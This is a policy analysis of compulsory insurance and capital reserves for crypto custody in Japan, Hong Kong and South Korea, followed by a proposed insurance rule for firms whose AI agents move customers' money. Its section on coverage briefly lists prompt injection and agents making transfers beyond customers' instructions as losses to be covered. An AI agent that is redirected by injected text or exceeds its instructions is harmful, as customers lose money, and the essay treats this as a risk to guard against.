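A reserve can still discourage large hot wallets by making them expensive. In Japan, every extra dollar in a hot wallet requires another dollar of the firm's own crypto. If that capital costs 5% a year, the firm pays five cents, while a 2% yearly chance of total theft adds only two cents of expected loss. Even a firm that ignored the risk of theft would therefore have a reason to keep little online. The Korean rule has a much weaker effect because a fixed minimum applies until an exchange's hot wallets hold about $40 million, so an extra dollar below that level adds no cost.

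The cost of a reserve depends on how much a firm holds online, not on how well it protects those assets. A firm whose employees share one password sets aside as much as a firm that films its key ceremony, if both hold the same amount online. An underwriter could charge the careless firm more or refuse to cover it.

A platform's own money, held in trust, also has an advantage for customers because it has no exclusions. Hong Kong's rules count losses from the platform's own errors and omissions as well as from hacking and theft, and a crime policy that excludes authorised transfers would leave out some of those losses.

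### Has compulsory cover changed anything?

Hong Kong began with a stricter rule. In 2019 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) expected platforms to insure all assets in hot storage and about 95% of those in cold storage. Firms said that cover was scarce and expensive. In 2023 the SFC lowered the cold-storage share to 50% and let platforms use their own money in place of insurance. A regulator can therefore require more cover than insurers readily supply, and then has to choose between relaxing the rule and closing firms that may be safe.

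The SFC has also kept adding direct rules. Timothy Loh's *Circular to licensed virtual asset trading platform operators* summarises the custody standards the SFC issued in August 2025, after failures in which staff approved fraudulent transactions without properly verifying them. Those weaknesses appeared whether firms used multi-signature wallets, multi-party computation or secure hardware. The SFC is still considering both insurance and limits on hot storage for its planned licensing of custodians, according to Reed Smith's *FSTB and SFC consult on proposed licensing regimes for virtual asset advisers*.

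South Korea is a better test, because its exchanges have had serious incidents since its requirement took effect. The Financial Services Commission (2024) announced that from July 2024 firms would need liability insurance or a reserve against hacking and computer failure. The title of Asia Insurance Review's *South Korea Insurers rush to offer protection products for virtual assets* (2024) suggests that insurers responded quickly. A mandate can evidently bring insurers into a market even when firms can comply by holding a reserve instead.

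Sixteen months later, thieves took about 44.5 billion won (roughly $30 million) from Upbit, a large Korean exchange. The ZDNet Korea article *디지털자산법 표류에…가상자산 해킹, 배상 기준이 없다* (홍, 2026) reports that Upbit's operator, Dunamu, repaid customers from its own assets. Another exchange, Bithumb, had promised to do the same after a theft of about 35 billion won in 2018, six years before the law. In both cases customers depended on a profitable company's willingness to pay, so the duty to hold cover made no visible difference. Required cover of 5% would have matched the Upbit theft only if the exchange's hot wallets had held 890 billion won.

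As 홍 explains, the law also didn't specify when firms owed customers compensation or how much, even though it required them to have money ready for it. Customers could sue under ordinary civil law, but they might have to prove how the loss happened and that the firm was to blame. Compulsory insurance does little for victims if the insured firm isn't clearly liable to them. In September 2026, someone moved users' assets without permission out of D'CENT, a mobile wallet from the Korean company IoTrust. By early November, the company had announced neither the size of the loss nor a plan to compensate anyone.

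The government now wants to fill that gap. Its draft law would make firms pay for hacks and system failures even if they were not at fault, unless the customer was grossly negligent or the contract provides otherwise. A firm that causes an incident by breaching the security rules could have to pay up to 10% of its revenue. 한 and 임 (2026), in *디지털자산 거래소, 해킹·전산장애땐 과실 없어도 배상*, report an industry objection that these measures together are excessive. They also report that a custodian handling all kinds of digital assets would need at least 2 billion won in capital. That is less than a twentieth of what Upbit lost, so a small firm could be liable for a theft it could not pay for.

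노 (2026) reports in *금융당국, 소규모 가상자산사업자에 콜드월렛 100% 전환 권고* that by December 2026, Korean exchanges kept over 95% of customers' assets in cold storage on average. This doesn't show that the 2024 law's insurance duty kept hot wallets small, because the law introduced an 80% cold-storage minimum on the same day, and there is no comparable average from before it. The Financial Services Commission's *New Enforcement Decree on the Protection of Virtual Asset Users* (2024) also lets the regulator set a higher minimum for a firm it is concerned about.

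In autumn 2026, thieves took more than 8 trillion won (over $5 billion) from Binance, more than three times the amount stolen from Bybit. *잇단 해킹에 거래소 '초긴장'···가상자산 보관 체계 대전환 기로* (한, 2026) reports that the Korean regulator then summoned exchanges and told them to move more assets offline. The regulator later recommended that exchanges with few withdrawals keep all their assets offline. We can't separate the effect of compulsory cover from that of these direct rules, or from that of the exchanges' fear of being next. Since the Korean reserve costs so little, the direct rules probably did more.

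Regulators also responded to a mistake with direct rules. After Bithumb paid customers in error, inspections led to new requirements for internal controls and real-time balance checks, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). An insurer could have demanded the same measures beforehand, but there is no sign that one did.

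No insurer is publicly known to have paid a claim under any of the six regimes after a large theft, though some may have paid privately. Judging by the public record, the case for compulsory cover rests on what it should do in theory.

### Proposals for AI

The European Parliament made the most detailed official proposal in October 2020. It wanted operators of high-risk AI systems to be liable regardless of fault and to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive and put the question off to a later review. It has since withdrawn the proposal.

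Academic proposals have focused on catastrophes. In 2024 Cristian Trout argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to insure against catastrophes, as nuclear operators do. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The usual objection to all such schemes is that insurers lack data. This is a more serious problem when cover is compulsory, because customers can't operate if insurers can't price the policy and so don't sell it.

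Trout and colleagues recommend gentler measures in their 2026 paper. Governments could recognise good private standards in their purchasing, and insurance regulators could set a date by which policies must stop covering AI implicitly. These steps would help a voluntary market develop, but a careless operator could still choose not to buy cover.

The proposal that applies most directly to agents' wallets came from the roundtable that Clifford Chance sponsored. It would require insurance for higher-value payments and rely on transparency for small ones. It also included staking, similar to the collateral that members of clearing systems deposit in case one of them fails to pay. Others at the meeting worried that regulators can reach only financial firms, so those firms would carry the burden while technology companies stayed outside the rules. One asked for relief for early-stage and low-volume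 businesses.

### A possible rule

A duty to insure is hardest to justify where owners risk only their own money. It makes more sense where a firm's agents control its customers' money. A workable rule might be:

*A firm whose service lets an agent move customers' money must hold insurance, or money in trust, equal to half of what all its customers together could lose before it freezes their agents.*

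The duty to insure falls on the firm that sells the service to the customer. This is often the wallet provider, which can see balances, enforce caps and stop transfers. If a separate company operates the agent, it could meet the duty by using an insured wallet provider. The model's developer is a poor choice because it usually doesn't know how much money its model controls. An insurer that pays for a loss caused by a flaw in the model could still try to recover the money from the developer.

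Compulsory cover for agents would have to pay for losses from stolen credentials, prompt injection, the agent's own errors and transfers beyond the customer's instructions. It could not exclude a transfer merely because the agent used a valid key. It would not cover poor but permitted trades or falls in price. It would also exclude harm to strangers, such as a break-in at another company, because nobody could calculate how much cover to require.

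Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers with $100,000 each, and a cap and a prompt freeze limit each customer's loss to $4,000. Customers could lose $40 million in total, so the provider needs half of that, $20 million, which is enough for the shared fault described earlier. Without caps it would need $500 million. If it used its own money at a cost of 5% a year, the caps would reduce the yearly cost per customer from $2,500 to $100. The provider would have a strong reason to use them even if no underwriter inspected its wallets.

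The regulator would have to insist that the $4,000 figure include money the agent has deposited at exchanges, automatic refills and any token approvals the agent can grant. If the firm's own servers enforce the caps, the regulator might reasonably count the full balances until the firm proves that one fault can't remove every cap.

A customer who can lose at most $500 hardly needs the protection of compulsory insurance, so firms should be exempt below that limit. The limit should apply per customer rather than per wallet, or a firm could split one customer's $10,000 among 20 wallets to avoid the duty. A firm with a million such customers could still lose $500 million of their money, so the exemption should end once its total exposure passes, say, $1 million. Almost all of today's x402 payments would fall outside the requirement, since they are tiny and mostly come from developers spending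 their own money.

**Open-source and foreign agents.** The duty to insure would apply to anyone who runs an agent for paying customers, but not to someone who only publishes an agent's code or runs it with their own wallet. A foreign firm would need cover if it sold to customers in the country, although a small one with no staff or assets there could probably ignore the rule.

Other companies could help enforce compulsory cover. Participants at the roundtable expected merchants to require that agents be certified, much as card networks require merchants to meet security standards. Facilitators, which submit x402 payments to the blockchain, could refuse wallets without proof of cover. Neither check would catch every agent, because a wallet address doesn't show whether it belongs to an agent or a person.

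### How the rule could fail

The first danger is that nobody sells the required cover. Even Cowbell's policy, the closest to what the rule needs, has no announced limits yet. A rule that accepted only insurance would let a handful of insurers decide which firms can operate. Hong Kong's approach is better, although expensive, because it lets firms hold a reserve of their own money instead. On the earlier figures, the reserve would cost about $160 a year per wallet, with $60 for expected losses and $100 for capital. Insurance would cost about $118 if an insurer offered it at the prices assumed there, so firms would have a reason to switch as it became available.

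A firm that holds a reserve instead of buying insurance has no underwriter to inspect it. To fill that gap, the regulator could require every firm, insured or not, to pay an independent tester to try to take more than the declared maximum from a few wallets. This would be direct regulation rather than an insurance requirement.

Firms might also comply only on paper by buying the cheapest policy, which would be full of exclusions and come from an insurer that asks few questions. Even honest insurers may not look closely. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the gap is large.

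In British motor insurance, an insurer generally has to pay the victim even if the driver broke the policy's conditions, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. If the same rule applied to agents, an insurer could not take premiums for years and then refuse to pay customers because the firm had turned off its caps. It would have to check the caps during the policy, since it could not recover the money from a bankrupt firm.

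Fixed costs would hurt small firms most. An independent test costing $20,000 adds $2 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers and $400 for a firm with 50. Letting small firms use a large provider's wallets and cover would solve most of this problem, but more agents would then depend on the same software. The regulator would be giving up competition and some protection against shared faults to lower costs, and I see no way to set the threshold that avoids this.

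Finally, compulsion could itself give every firm the same weakness. Suppose all insurers adopt a standard that limits transfers but overlooks token approvals, and every firm meets it. A thief who got half the agents in the example to approve a fraudulent program could take $500 million, and the provider's $20 million of cover would repay customers 4% of it. In a voluntary market, some firms would have used different safeguards. The regulator can reduce this danger by specifying the maximum loss and letting firms choose how to stay within it, as the SFC did when it made its 2025 custody standards neutral between technologies. Insurers would also have to report every loss that exceeded the declared maximum, so that the others could correct the standard before a thief used the same gap again.

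A government could require caps and a fast freeze without requiring insurance. Korean regulators are moving in this direction with exchanges. *해킹 징후만 보여도 입출금 차단···가상자산거래소 규제 강화* (박, 2026) reports that they plan to let exchanges block withdrawals at the first sign of a hack. An official can check a cap on an agent's wallet about as easily as an underwriter can, so most of the safety benefit wouldn't require an insurer. Compulsory cover would still pay customers when a firm can't, and would charge the firm for every dollar it lets an agent put at risk.
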